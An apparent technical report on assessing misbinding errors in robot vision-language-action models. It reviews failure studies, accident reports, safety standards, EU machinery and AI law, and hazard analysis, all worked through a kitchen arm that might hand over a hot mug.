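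A simulated trial in Zhang, Huang and colleagues' *World Action Agent* (2026) comes close to the fourth form. A general vision-language model, not a VLA, controlled the robot step by step through software tools. The robot had to fetch a patterned bowl from a cabinet, but the model lost track of the bowl, and the robot approached a different one on the stove and later tried to grasp a ramekin.

The target's identity seems to have passed from one object to the next. But the model searched for the target again several times during the trial, so each switch could instead be a new error in matching the description to the scene. The researchers selected this case and two other failures from 200 trials, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

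Long instructions cause another kind of error. *APT* describes a real arm that had to put a tea bag in a box, close the box, and then put a pepper on a blue plate. When π0.5 was given the two parts of such a task as separate instructions, it performed about as well as the paper's proposed model. When it was given both parts in a single instruction, it failed all 20 trials, while the proposed model succeeded in 13.

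*APT* attributes 12 of π0.5's failures to confusion about which part of the job to do, and the other 8 to errors about the object or place within a part. In one failed trial, π0.5 put the objects from both parts into the box, including the pepper, although only the tea bag belonged there. This resembles an error about roles in a relation, but *APT* gives a simpler explanation, that the model treated the whole instruction as one storage task. Some of the 8 other failures may be misbindings, but the published categories are too broad to tell.

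In simulation, *APT* also measured how often the robot followed the instruction, whether or not it completed the task. With familiar objects, π0.5 followed the instruction in 98% of trials and succeeded in 84%, so most of its failures were physical. With unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings, it followed the instruction in 62% and succeeded in 50%, so most of its failures there began with not following the instruction.

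The broadest review of failures is *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It covers a model based on π0.5 that had won a competition in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulator of furnished homes. Eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings, ten for each of 50 household chores, and sorted the failures into ten categories. The most common problem was failing to grasp an object. Another category, confusion between objects, does not separate misbinding from misrecognition.

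Rasouli and colleagues classify some failures that look like swapped roles as confusion between tasks. In one case the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack, and in another it carried a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge. Storing food and tidying shoes are separate chores, and the policy probably carried out part of a chore that nobody had asked for, which is closer to habit than to a wrong binding.

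The usual BEHAVIOR-1K score can also hide misbinding, because it depends only on where the objects end up. A robot could carry the hot mug to a person, put it back, bring the empty one and still get full marks. Rasouli and colleagues therefore added penalties for unsafe handling, such as dropping a fragile object or leaving a mug on its side. In 17 of the 20 chores they scored this way, the winning model mishandled at least one of the objects it was supposed to move. Their metrics still do not record whether the robot first picked up the wrong object.

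### What accident reports show

On the evening of 7 November 2023, an industrial robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a robot company and had come to check whether the machine was working properly. Its arm seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* reported that the robot had misidentified him. The Telegraph's *Man crushed to death by robot* (2023) said it mistook him for a box of vegetables, and Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) cited local reports that it could not distinguish him from a box of vegetables.

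The police gave a different account in Associated Press' *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023). The head of investigations at the local station said that the machine did not use advanced AI and simply moved boxes onto pallets. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) carried the same statement. Another police official, speaking anonymously, said that this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". The official said that the robot's sensors detect boxes. Security video indicated that the man had approached it holding a box, which probably set off the machine.

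If this account is right, the sensor correctly detected a box and the robot reached for it. The danger was that it moved while a man was within reach, which it could do without attributing any property to him. The official's account was preliminary, however, and police were still investigating possible defects and design problems.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes the Goseong death and reproduces The Telegraph's version. Someone counting misidentifications from the headlines in such a database would probably include this case. An assessor should therefore look for police, court or regulator findings before using an entry as evidence of misbinding.

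Other reported robot accidents concern people who were too close to a moving machine. In March 2023, a robot in Gunsan, South Korea, seriously injured a worker who was examining it, according to the Associated Press. In January 2025, a robotic arm in Queensland, Australia, reactivated and broke three of a worker's ribs. The court summary from Queensland's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor points to a failure to isolate the arm, which would have meant cutting off its energy supply before anyone worked near it. These accidents reveal little about how robots choose objects.

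The March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, is more relevant because the car's software misidentified a person. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

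The crash that killed Herzberg was mainly a recognition error. The software also lost her earlier positions, which resembles the fourth form of misbinding because it failed to carry information about an object forward in time. However, it did not give her another object's history. The crash also shows how a functional insufficiency can kill. The car's sensors had detected her, but its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

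Investigators could reconstruct these errors because the car's software recorded a classification and a predicted path for each object. A typical VLA turns images into movements without producing such a record. If the kitchen arm scalded someone, investigators might have the camera images, the instruction and a record of the arm's movements. They might be unable to tell from this evidence that misbinding had caused the accident, even if it had.

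### Gaps in the evidence

None of these experiments had a robot hand a hot drink to a person. Tien-Smith and colleagues used one type of small arm in a windowless room with fixed lighting, and their scenes had at most five objects to choose from. The weighing trials, the household chores and the search for the bowl were simulated. Most of the policies were research models fine-tuned on small datasets, with as few as 30 demonstrations per task in *APT*. A commercial developer might use far more data for a narrower set of tasks.

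The failure rates are poor estimates of how often a robot would hand over the wrong mug in a real kitchen. They may be too high because researchers chose pairings of words and objects that were absent from the models' training, or too low because a kitchen has changing light, more clutter and people who move things while the arm is working.

Workplace records do not fill this gap. About 95% of robot injuries occur in manufacturing, according to The Asia Business Daily, and many factory robots repeat a programmed movement instead of choosing an object in response to a spoken request. Accident reports also leave out errors that hurt nobody. For example, if the arm hands someone the wrong mug after the water has gone cold, the person will probably put it down and ask again.

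## The standards and laws a robot can be assessed against

At the end of 2026, an assessor can draw on about a dozen standards and laws, but none contains a test for misbinding. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Most machine and robot standards focus on breakdowns and dangerous movements, but the kitchen arm can scald someone while working normally and moving gently.

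### General machine safety

ISO 12100 (2010) is the general standard for assessing a machine's risks. The designer defines the machine's limits, such as its intended uses and the space it works in, then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk from each and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, the designer first tries to remove the hazard by changing the design, then adds guards or protective devices, and relies on warnings only for any risk that remains.

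The ISO 12100 risk assessment process applies whatever the cause of the harm. A scald is a hazard whether a sensor broke or the model attached "empty" to the wrong mug, so an assessor can insist that the risk assessment include misbinding. But the standard has no method for finding the scenes where a model makes this error or for estimating how often it occurs.

ISO 13849-1 (2023) covers safety functions, such as stopping the arm when someone comes too close. It grades their reliability from level a to level e. Level d, for example, corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million. The level depends partly on how long the parts last, whether there are backup channels and what share of failures self-tests detect.

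If the arm had a temperature safeguard in its gripper, an assessor could use ISO 13849 to show that the sensor and stop circuit rarely break, but not that a working sensor would detect boiling water inside a thick mug. The standard also has rules against design and software errors, but these rely on engineers specifying what the software should do and checking the code against that specification. Engineers can't check a VLA's judgment of which mug is empty this way, because no line of its code determines it.

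The policy itself could hardly serve as a safety function. If the arm handled ten requests an hour and chose the hot mug in one of every 100, it would make an error every ten hours on average, which is 100,000 times the highest failure rate allowed at level d.

### Robot standards

ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, on 5 February 2025. Part 1 covers only robots for industrial environments and treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm cannot do anything useful until it has a gripper and a task. Part 2 covers the finished application. Many of the protections concern the robot's own movement, such as its speed and the force of a collision. An arm that slowly holds out a mug of near-boiling water could comply with all of these limits and still scald someone.

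ISO 13482 is more relevant to a kitchen robot. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots and has a clause on incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. The clause requires the designer to keep the risk from wrong decisions acceptable, either by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. Handing over the wrong mug counts as a wrong decision, but the clause sets no error rate and includes no test for confusion between objects.

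The 2014 edition was also designed for robots that travel, assist a person's movements or carry people, so it does not suit an arm fixed to a counter well. The second edition will cover personal and commercial service robots more generally, but not industrial or medical ones. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a final draft registered for formal approval. The published summary mentions physical contact with people and functional safety, but not perception errors.

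Existing standards cover humanoid robots even less well. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stable when standing still. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial robots that have to balance actively. In its proposal, ISO explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The new standard was still at the committee draft stage in June 2026. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a component maker in the working group, development began in July 2025 and has a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028.

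The new standard may not cover hot drinks even then. According to the project entry in the catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, the European draft (*prEN ISO 25785-1*) excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous by nature, such as molten metals and acids. Near-boiling water could plausibly count as such a load. If it does, a humanoid in a factory canteen could meet the standard without anyone having assessed how it handles hot mugs.

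### Standards for road vehicles and AI

ISO 21448 deals directly with errors that occur without a fault. Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, reduce the resulting risk, gather evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the system after release. ISO wrote it for road vehicles, so a robot developer can adopt its method by analogy but cannot claim that the robot conforms to it. In June 2026, BSI's catalogue listed the identical British edition, *BS ISO 21448:2022* (2022), as current but under review. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the review alone does not mean major changes are coming.

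To apply the method to the kitchen arm, an assessor has to consider counters, lighting and other objects instead of roads, weather and traffic, and must also analyse the wording of requests. The person at the counter has less chance than a driver to correct an error.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 21448 and the fault standard ISO 26262 to machine learning in road vehicles. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, observe that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts attention from the implementation to the data and tools. For the kitchen arm, this would mean checking whether the mug to be handed over stood on the right in nearly all the demonstrations. But Werling and colleagues point out that the standard assumes someone has translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error limits for the AI component. A developer using it for the arm would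 still have to decide how often the model may confuse two mugs.

ISO and IEC, the international body for electrical standards, cover AI in safety functions more generally in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024). It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that is outside the function but can affect it. The VLA could be the second kind. The temperature safeguard has to work every time the VLA picks up the hot mug, so a higher misbinding rate puts more demands on that safeguard. TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to add requirements, but its parts were still drafts in 2025, so an assessor should check their status before relying on them.

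UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case from the developer. Perception and machine learning are among the topics to cover, which makes it harder for a developer to leave out misbinding. The standard deals mainly with vehicles that drive without human supervision, although its title refers to products in general. It sets no pass mark for perception, so the developer has to justify one.

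### One framework or two

Engineers disagree about whether functional insufficiencies need a separate framework from faults. ISO 21448 keeps them separate because they require different measures. Werling and colleagues, who work at BMW, the safety company Exida and elsewhere, argue for a single framework. They used theirs to develop a BMW system, since approved by regulators, that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h.

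Their account of ISO 26262 shows why ISO added a second standard. If nobody specified that a car should slow down on bad roads, driving fast into a pothole is not a malfunction under ISO 26262, so the analysis misses it. The standard also expects engineers to resolve every error they identify. This does not work for perception, because even a much-improved system will miss a pedestrian under some combination of conditions. Similarly, a robot developer could not guarantee that a VLA will never mix up two mugs.

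Werling and colleagues object that applying both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 creates duplicate work and can leave gaps in responsibility. Their main argument is that faults and errors are harder to separate when no driver is ready to step in. In a lane-keeping system with a driver, a simple limiter can prevent violent steering, and the driver can correct a gentle drift. Engineers can then apply ISO 26262 to the limiter and ISO 21448 to the drift, with a target such as one failure to keep the lane per 1,000 hours. Without that driver, safety depends on the same components having few faults and making few errors.

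Analyzing faults separately can understate the risk. Suppose the kitchen arm picks up the hot mug in one of every 100 requests. The temperature sensor is broken in one of every 10,000 requests, and when it works, it fails to detect the heat in one of every 50. If these events are independent, an analysis of sensor faults alone gives a one-in-a-million risk of handing over the hot mug. Including the working sensor's errors raises the risk to about one in 5,000, which is 200 times higher.

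Werling and colleagues accept that faults and performance limits need different measures, so the dispute is mostly about how to organise the work. They also argue that a leaner framework is safer, which is plausible but hard to test. For the kitchen arm, it makes sense to use different methods to find faults and wrong bindings but combine both in one risk estimate. The case for two frameworks is stronger if a simple safeguard can stop the arm from handing over any hot object, because that safeguard would serve the same purpose as the steering limiter.

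### The EU Machinery Regulation

The main EU law for such robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. An arm sold for use in a café would normally count as machinery. An arm sold for home kitchens might be excluded, because the regulation doesn't cover household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment rules. The low-voltage and radio equipment rules have no requirements specific to self-evolving machines.

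Manufacturers of machinery must carry out a risk assessment with much the same steps as ISO 12100. It must cover foreseeable misuse and any later changes in behaviour that they intend the machine to learn. They must also design control systems so that neither faults nor "errors in the control system logic" lead to hazardous situations. Such errors could include a wrong binding, although a manufacturer might argue that the phrase refers only to programmed instructions. The general duty to prevent hazardous situations applies under either reading.

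The regulation allows that the state of the art may not fully meet its safety objectives. A manufacturer could point out that no VLA binds properties perfectly, but this would be a weak excuse for the kitchen arm if a cheap design change, such as keeping hot mugs out of its reach, would remove the hazard.

Additional rules apply to control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy:

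- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must make it possible to keep these data for a year.

A robot can hand over the hot mug while staying within its permitted space. The recording rule would help investigators work out what the temperature safeguard did, but it may not require a record of why the VLA chose that mug.

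The regulation also requires an outside body, not just the manufacturer, to assess machine-learning systems that have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions. The European Union justifies this in the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, by citing the systems' opacity and dependence on data, among other characteristics. The recitals exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions.

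People disagree about whether this applies to a VLA whose weights no longer change after training. The model does not learn while in use, but nobody programmed its behaviour step by step either. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company with a commercial interest in a broad interpretation, thinks that most machine-learning components will count as self-evolving, including models frozen after training. Official guidance may settle the question, but only draft chapters exist so far, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

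Even if the VLA counts as self-evolving, it may not perform a safety function, which the regulation defines as a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk. Choosing a mug is part of the arm's ordinary work. If the developer adds a second neural network to detect hot mugs and block the handover, that network performs a safety function and could need outside assessment, even though the VLA that creates the danger might not. An assessor should therefore check whether the manufacturer relies on the VLA's correct choices to reduce the risk, because in that case choosing a mug is arguably a safety function too.

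Manufacturers can usually show compliance by following harmonised standards, European standards that the EU recognises for this purpose. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, reports that no harmonised standards on AI were available under the regulation in August 2026. The regulation's recitals allow other technical solutions if the manufacturer demonstrates compliance in the technical file. An analysis modelled on ISO 21448 could provide part of that evidence.

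### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act would have applied its requirements for high-risk systems directly to some AI systems in machinery, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, changed this. Only a few of the Act's provisions still apply directly to machinery, including the rule for deciding which systems are high-risk. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

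The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, records, human oversight and accuracy, and on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. The accuracy and data rules could help an assessor demand evidence about misbinding. Their value will depend on the wording, because a robot could score well on a single overall accuracy figure and still perform poorly with two similar mugs. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use relevant ones from the AI Act.

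*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) criticises the change for leaving workers' protection uncertain. It describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record explaining why. EUROGIP counters that the change is meant to reorganise the obligations and that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements still apply. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to the same date in 2028.

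The new requirements might not apply to the kitchen arm's VLA at all. The AI Act defines safety components more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does, because it includes components whose failure or malfunction endangers people. However, the Act treats such a component as high-risk only if the product also needs third-party assessment. Whether the VLA is covered may therefore depend on the unresolved questions about self-evolving behaviour and safety functions.

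### A comparison with the United States

The United States has no general requirement for an outside body to approve a robot's safety before sale. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous consumer products already on the market. Manufacturers often follow voluntary standards, including the American version of ISO 10218.

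The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of security risks in July 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). New models on the list cannot get the authorisation they generally need to be imported or sold. The measure broadly targets mobile robots that collect detailed information about their surroundings. It applies to these robots based on where they are made, regardless of how often they confuse one object with another.

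### Status and gaps

| Text | Status | What it demands about misbinding | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Published in 2010 | A risk assessment that covers hazards whatever their cause | How to find and count wrong bindings |
| ISO 13849-1 | Published in 2023 | Reliable safety functions, which can limit the harm | Errors by parts that have not failed |
| ISO 10218 | Current edition published in 2025 | Nothing specific; it covers risks from industrial robots | Home kitchens and tests for choosing the right object |
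| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition published; successor at final draft in June 2026 | Acceptable risk from wrong autonomous decisions (2014 edition) | Error rates and tests for misbinding |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Nothing specific in its published scope | Non-industrial settings and dangerous loads |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022; under review in June 2026 | By analogy, a search for triggering conditions and evidence of acceptable risk | How to adapt the method to robots |
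| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | By analogy, suitable training data and error limits for the model | How to derive those limits from the overall risk |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024 | Nothing binding; guidance on AI and safety functions | Requirements and pass marks |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Drafts in 2025 | Planned requirements for AI in safety functions | Whether they will cover a VLA outside those functions |
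| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | A safety case that addresses perception and machine learning | The acceptable misbinding rate |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A risk assessment and control systems that prevent hazardous situations | Whether a frozen VLA needs outside assessment |
| EU AI Act | Amended in July 2026; corresponding machinery rules due by 2 August 2028 | Little directly; future rules on data and accuracy for high-risk systems | The wording of those rules and whether they cover the VLA |

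## Working out what harm a wrong binding can do

Under ISO 21448, the developer of the kitchen arm first works out what harm could result if the arm attached a property to the wrong object, and only later which scenes make that error likely. This order keeps a hazard in the analysis even when nobody yet knows what would cause it.

Robot standards largely leave the choice of analysis method to the developer. Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues (2021) noted this gap for robots that work beside people without a fence in *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application*. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the losses to prevent. The analyst considers what would happen if the controller gave each command at the wrong time, left it out or continued it for too long. For the kitchen arm, this would quickly identify the hazard of holding out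 a hot mug. STPA gives less guidance on the many ways of mixing up objects that could lead to that hazard, and an older technique based on guide words suits that task better.

### The operational domain

The analysis needs boundaries, and the operational domain sets them. It states the tasks, objects, places, people and instructions for which the developer intends the robot to be safe. For the kitchen arm, it could look like this:

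- Tasks: pick up one object and either set it down on the counter or hand it to a person. The arm does not pour, cut or cook.
- Objects: mugs, drinking glasses, plastic tumblers, trays, chopping boards and kitchen knives, at most ten at a time. Mugs may hold liquids up to boiling point.
- Place: one counter in a staff kitchen, under normal room lighting.
- People: adults. One person gives instructions, but others may move objects while the arm is working.
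- Instructions: requests in English for one object, identified by its kind, contents, condition, position or owner.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two ways to read such a list, both taken from a format for automated vehicles. A restrictive definition excludes whatever it does not mention, and a permissive one includes it. The restrictive reading is better here because nobody could list every unsuitable thing in a kitchen. A glass jug then stays outside the domain until someone adds it and repeats the analysis.

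An exclusion protects people only if something enforces it. If the developer struck hot liquids from the list, the analysis would no longer include the scald, but people would still put tea on the counter. Likewise, if the developer cannot keep children away from the arm, they count among the people at risk.

### Properties and guide words

The next step is to list the properties that could lead to someone being hurt if the model attached them to the wrong object. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can plan household tasks safely, offers a starting point. It defines 41 causes of hazards, most of which link an action to an object's properties, such as its temperature, cleanliness, contents or material. For example, wiping a stove burner is dangerous only when the burner is hot.

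A borrowed list can have gaps. CAPSafe has no action for handing an object to a person, so none of its 41 causes covers offering someone a hot drink. It also leaves out ownership, whereas *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes the loss of personal belongings among seven categories drawn partly from ISO 13482. Six properties seem enough for the kitchen arm: full, hot, sharp, fragile, contaminated and belonging to a particular person. Their opposites matter too, because the scald begins when the robot binds "empty" to a full mug.

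Guide words come from hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which engineers developed for chemical plants in the 1970s. A team combines a part of the system, one of its parameters and a guide word, then asks what would follow. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, its flow and the words "too much". It also notes that the standard words need changes to fit the tasks of an automated vehicle. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision and published the result as a checklist.

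For binding, the part is an object and the parameter is one of its properties. Five guide words describe how the attachment can go wrong:

- Swapped: two objects exchange a property. The model treats the full mug as empty and the empty one as full.
- Copied to a neighbour: a property stays with its owner but also spreads to another object. The model treats both mugs as empty.
- Merged: the model treats two objects as one. A knife lying on a tray becomes part of the tray.
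- Lost over time: the model attaches the property correctly at first, then loses track when objects move or something blocks the view.
- No object fits: nothing in the scene has the requested property, and the model attaches it to something anyway.

The last case can also put a hot mug in someone's hand, although it is not strictly misbinding. An arm that follows its instruction always takes the hot mug after a swap, but may take it only about half the time after a copy, because both mugs then appear to fit the instruction.

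Six kinds of object, six properties and five guide words give 180 combinations. Many are meaningless, such as a sharp mug, but someone still has to go through them. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP suffers from this growth in combinations and that its success depends heavily on the analysts. If the analysts write down why they dropped each combination, an assessor can check their judgment. Six of the remaining combinations are below.

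| Guide word | Property and object | Hazardous behaviour | Hazardous event | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | Full and hot, mug | The arm lifts the hot mug when someone asks for the empty one | It holds out the mug and the person reaches for it | Scald |
| Copied to a neighbour | Clean, chopping board | The arm picks up a board with raw chicken juice on it | Someone who asked for a clean board cuts salad on it | Food poisoning |
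| Merged | Sharp, knife on a tray | The arm lifts the tray as if nothing lay on it | The tray tilts and the knife slides towards the person | Cut |
| Lost over time | Belonging to a person, mug | Someone moves two mugs and the arm takes the wrong one | A person with a milk allergy gets cow's milk instead of oat milk | Allergic reaction |
| No object fits | Empty, mug | Both mugs are full and the arm lifts one anyway | It holds out the mug and the person reaches for it | Scald |
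| Swapped | Fragile, glass | The arm grips a glass as hard as a plastic tumbler | The glass breaks next to the person's hand | Cut |

In a variant of the first row, the arm picks up the correct mug, but the model treats the hot mug next to it as empty. On the way, the arm may pass too close to the hot mug and knock it over. The analysis therefore has to cover objects the robot was not asked to pick up.

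According to *Physical AI* (2026), a hazard record should also contain triggering conditions and observable signals. The developer can add the triggering conditions later, when studying causes, but some signals are already clear. For instance, a full mug weighs more than an empty one, and the arm could measure the weight as it lifts the mug.

### Rating the hazards

Car and machine engineers rate hazards on different scales. ISO 26262, the car standard for faults, uses severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). ISO 21448 reuses these ratings mainly to decide which hazards need further study. A hazard that injures nobody, or that people can generally control, needs no further study. ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard for safety functions, has only two classes each for severity (S1 and S2), frequency of exposure (F1 and F2) and possibility of avoidance (P1 and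 P2).

The two scales could rate the same scalded hand differently. On the car scale it would probably be S1 (light or moderate injury), because the higher classes start with severe and life-threatening injuries. On the machinery scale it could be S2 (serious and normally irreversible injury), because a deep burn can leave permanent scars. An EU injury-rating table, available as the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Attachment A EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, has a separate row for burns and scalds and may be a better guide than either scale.

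On the car scale, exposure would be how often someone asks for the empty mug while a hot one is within the arm's reach. On the machinery scale, it is how often and for how long a person is exposed to the hazard. If people take objects from the arm ten times an hour, a cautious assessor would choose the higher class, F2, for every row of the table, even if hot mugs are rare.

Controllability is the hardest rating to transfer. A driver has a steering wheel and brakes, is supposed to be watching the road and can often see that the car is drifting. The person at the counter has no controls and may be looking elsewhere. The hot mug also looks like the one they asked for, so they may have no warning until they are holding it. A driver who steps in usually makes the situation safer, but the person at the counter will naturally reach for the mug, which completes the hazardous event. Letting go once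 it feels hot could make matters worse by spilling the water.

With these differences in mind, the six hazards could receive the following ratings.

| Hazard | Car scale | Machinery scale | Can the person avoid the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot mug instead of the empty one | S1, E4, C3 | S2, F2, P2 | Hardly; it looks like the right mug |
| Contaminated chopping board | S1, E3, C2 | S1, F2, P1 | Often, if the juice is visible |
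| Knife sliding off a tray | S1, E3, C2 | S2, F2, P1 | Often; the knife is in plain view |
| Someone else's drink | S3, E2, C3 | S2, F2, P2 | Hardly; the two milks look alike |
| Hot mug when no mug is empty | S1, E3, C3 | S2, F2, P2 | Hardly; nothing warns the person |
| Glass breaking in the gripper | S1, E3, C3 | S1, F2, P2 | Hardly; it breaks without warning |

These classifications are judgments, and another team might place some of them one class higher or lower. Language models can help with a first ranking. Farag and colleagues averaged severity scores from two models, and three human judges agreed with the resulting order in 93.3% of 30 pairs of hazards. But the two hazards in each pair came from different severity levels, which made them easier to compare. A ranking also does not show how much risk is acceptable.

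The mixed-up drink has the highest severity even though the arm's movement looks harmless. Hazards like this are easy to overlook. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve vision-language models that controlled a simulated arm through software tools. Poisoning tasks, such as putting a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach, ended in harm in 61.1% of trials, the highest share of any category. The models mentioned the hazard in only 7.8% of them. A human analyst may do better, but should still rate severity by the injury and ignore how dramatic the movement looks.

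On the machinery scale, a combination of S2, F2 and P2 requires level e, the strictest reliability level, for any safety function meant to prevent the harm. Level e allows less than one dangerous failure per ten million hours, but the developer still needs a separate limit on wrong choices made by parts that are working.

### How long an error has to last

A model that attaches "empty" to the wrong mug in one camera image may do no harm, because the arm can change course before it touches anything if the model gets the next image right. The error becomes dangerous if it lasts until the gripper has gripped and lifted the hot mug. A hazardous error pattern describes how long an output has to be wrong, and at what point in the task, to cause hazardous behaviour. Engineers find the pattern by working backwards from the behaviour to the errors that could cause it.

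They first need to decide when it is too late to correct the error. Chen and colleagues record a "commit" event when a robot reaches a position from which it is about to complete the hazardous act. *SAFESTAGE* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first moment at which moving the requested object could upset a safe arrangement, so approaching the object usually does not count. For the scald, the latest possible cutoff is when the person takes the mug. The robot's grasp of the mug is a more cautious cutoff, because a policy that has only learned to complete handovers may have no practice in putting a mug back.

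The time available also depends on how often the policy processes new images. Many VLAs produce a sequence of movements from one set of images and carry out several of them before processing the next set. Luo and colleagues ran their policies at 15 commands per second. At that rate, an arm that carries out 8 commands between updates gets new information every 0.53 seconds, while one that carries out 50 gets it every 3.33 seconds.

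Suppose the arm closes its gripper 2.5 seconds after it starts to reach and needs 0.5 seconds to process an image and change course. A correct look then has to come within the first 2.0 seconds. The number of looks in that time is

n = ⌈(T − r) · f / k⌉

where T is the time until the grasp, r the reaction time, f the number of commands per second and k the number of steps between looks. The brackets mean rounding up, because the first look comes at time zero.

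| Steps between looks | Times of the looks | Looks in time to prevent the grasp | Wrong looks in a row that the arm can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0.53, 1.07 and 1.60 s | 4 | 3 |
| 50 | 0 s | 1 | 0 |

If the arm carries out 8 steps before the policy sees the scene again, the model can be wrong for the first 1.6 seconds and still recover. If it carries out 50, misreading the scene once is enough for the arm to pick up the hot mug and hold it for 0.83 seconds before the policy sees the scene again. The relevant number is how many steps the arm carries out, which may be smaller than the number the model predicts.

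Shorter sequences make the arm look more often, which helps against errors that come and go between looks but does little against errors that persist. If each look had an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong, all four would be wrong only once in 10,000 reaches, compared with one in ten for the single look. But the looks are not independent, because the same model processes nearly the same view of the same two mugs each time, so whatever caused the first error is likely to cause it again.

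Timing matters as well as duration. If the mugs are close together, three correct looks followed by a wrong one could still send the gripper to the hot mug at the last moment. A limit on the total number of wrong looks would miss this, so the error pattern has to give extra weight to the looks just before the grasp.

Other hazards leave different amounts of time to intervene. *SAFEVLA-BENCH* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how long safety violations lasted in simulated tasks. Excessive contact forces typically lasted one to four control steps, or at most 200 milliseconds. When a robot tilted an object too far, the tilt typically lasted 24 to 57 steps. A wrong grasp is more like the tilt, because it continues until the arm corrects it. There may be time to stop the handover, but only if something checks the mug after the grasp.

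### When a completed task is still dangerous

Most robot benchmarks, including BEHAVIOR-1K for household chores, measure success only by where the objects end up. The developer therefore has to define the harmful condition separately from the goal, as several recent benchmarks do.

Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks, each of which a robot can complete safely or unsafely. In one, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. Across four policies, 33.74% of runs reached the goal, but only 9.84% did so safely, so about 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. When the instruction spelled out the precaution, success fell to 22.02%, and 73% of the successful runs were still unsafe. These figures overstate the danger of ordinary work because each task has a built-in hazard.

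Fan and colleagues avoided this problem by applying safety limits to existing tasks. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. Some violations were minor, since moving another object by more than 5 millimetres counted as one. In one task, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, which may mean that the task or the limit needs changing. The policy with the highest success rate, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

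Counting only completed accidents can also make a clumsy robot look safer than it is. When Chen and colleagues told simulated robots to insert an object into a power outlet, the policy NORA reached the point of no return more often than VLA-Adapter (62% of trials against 46%), but completed the act slightly less often (34% against 36%).

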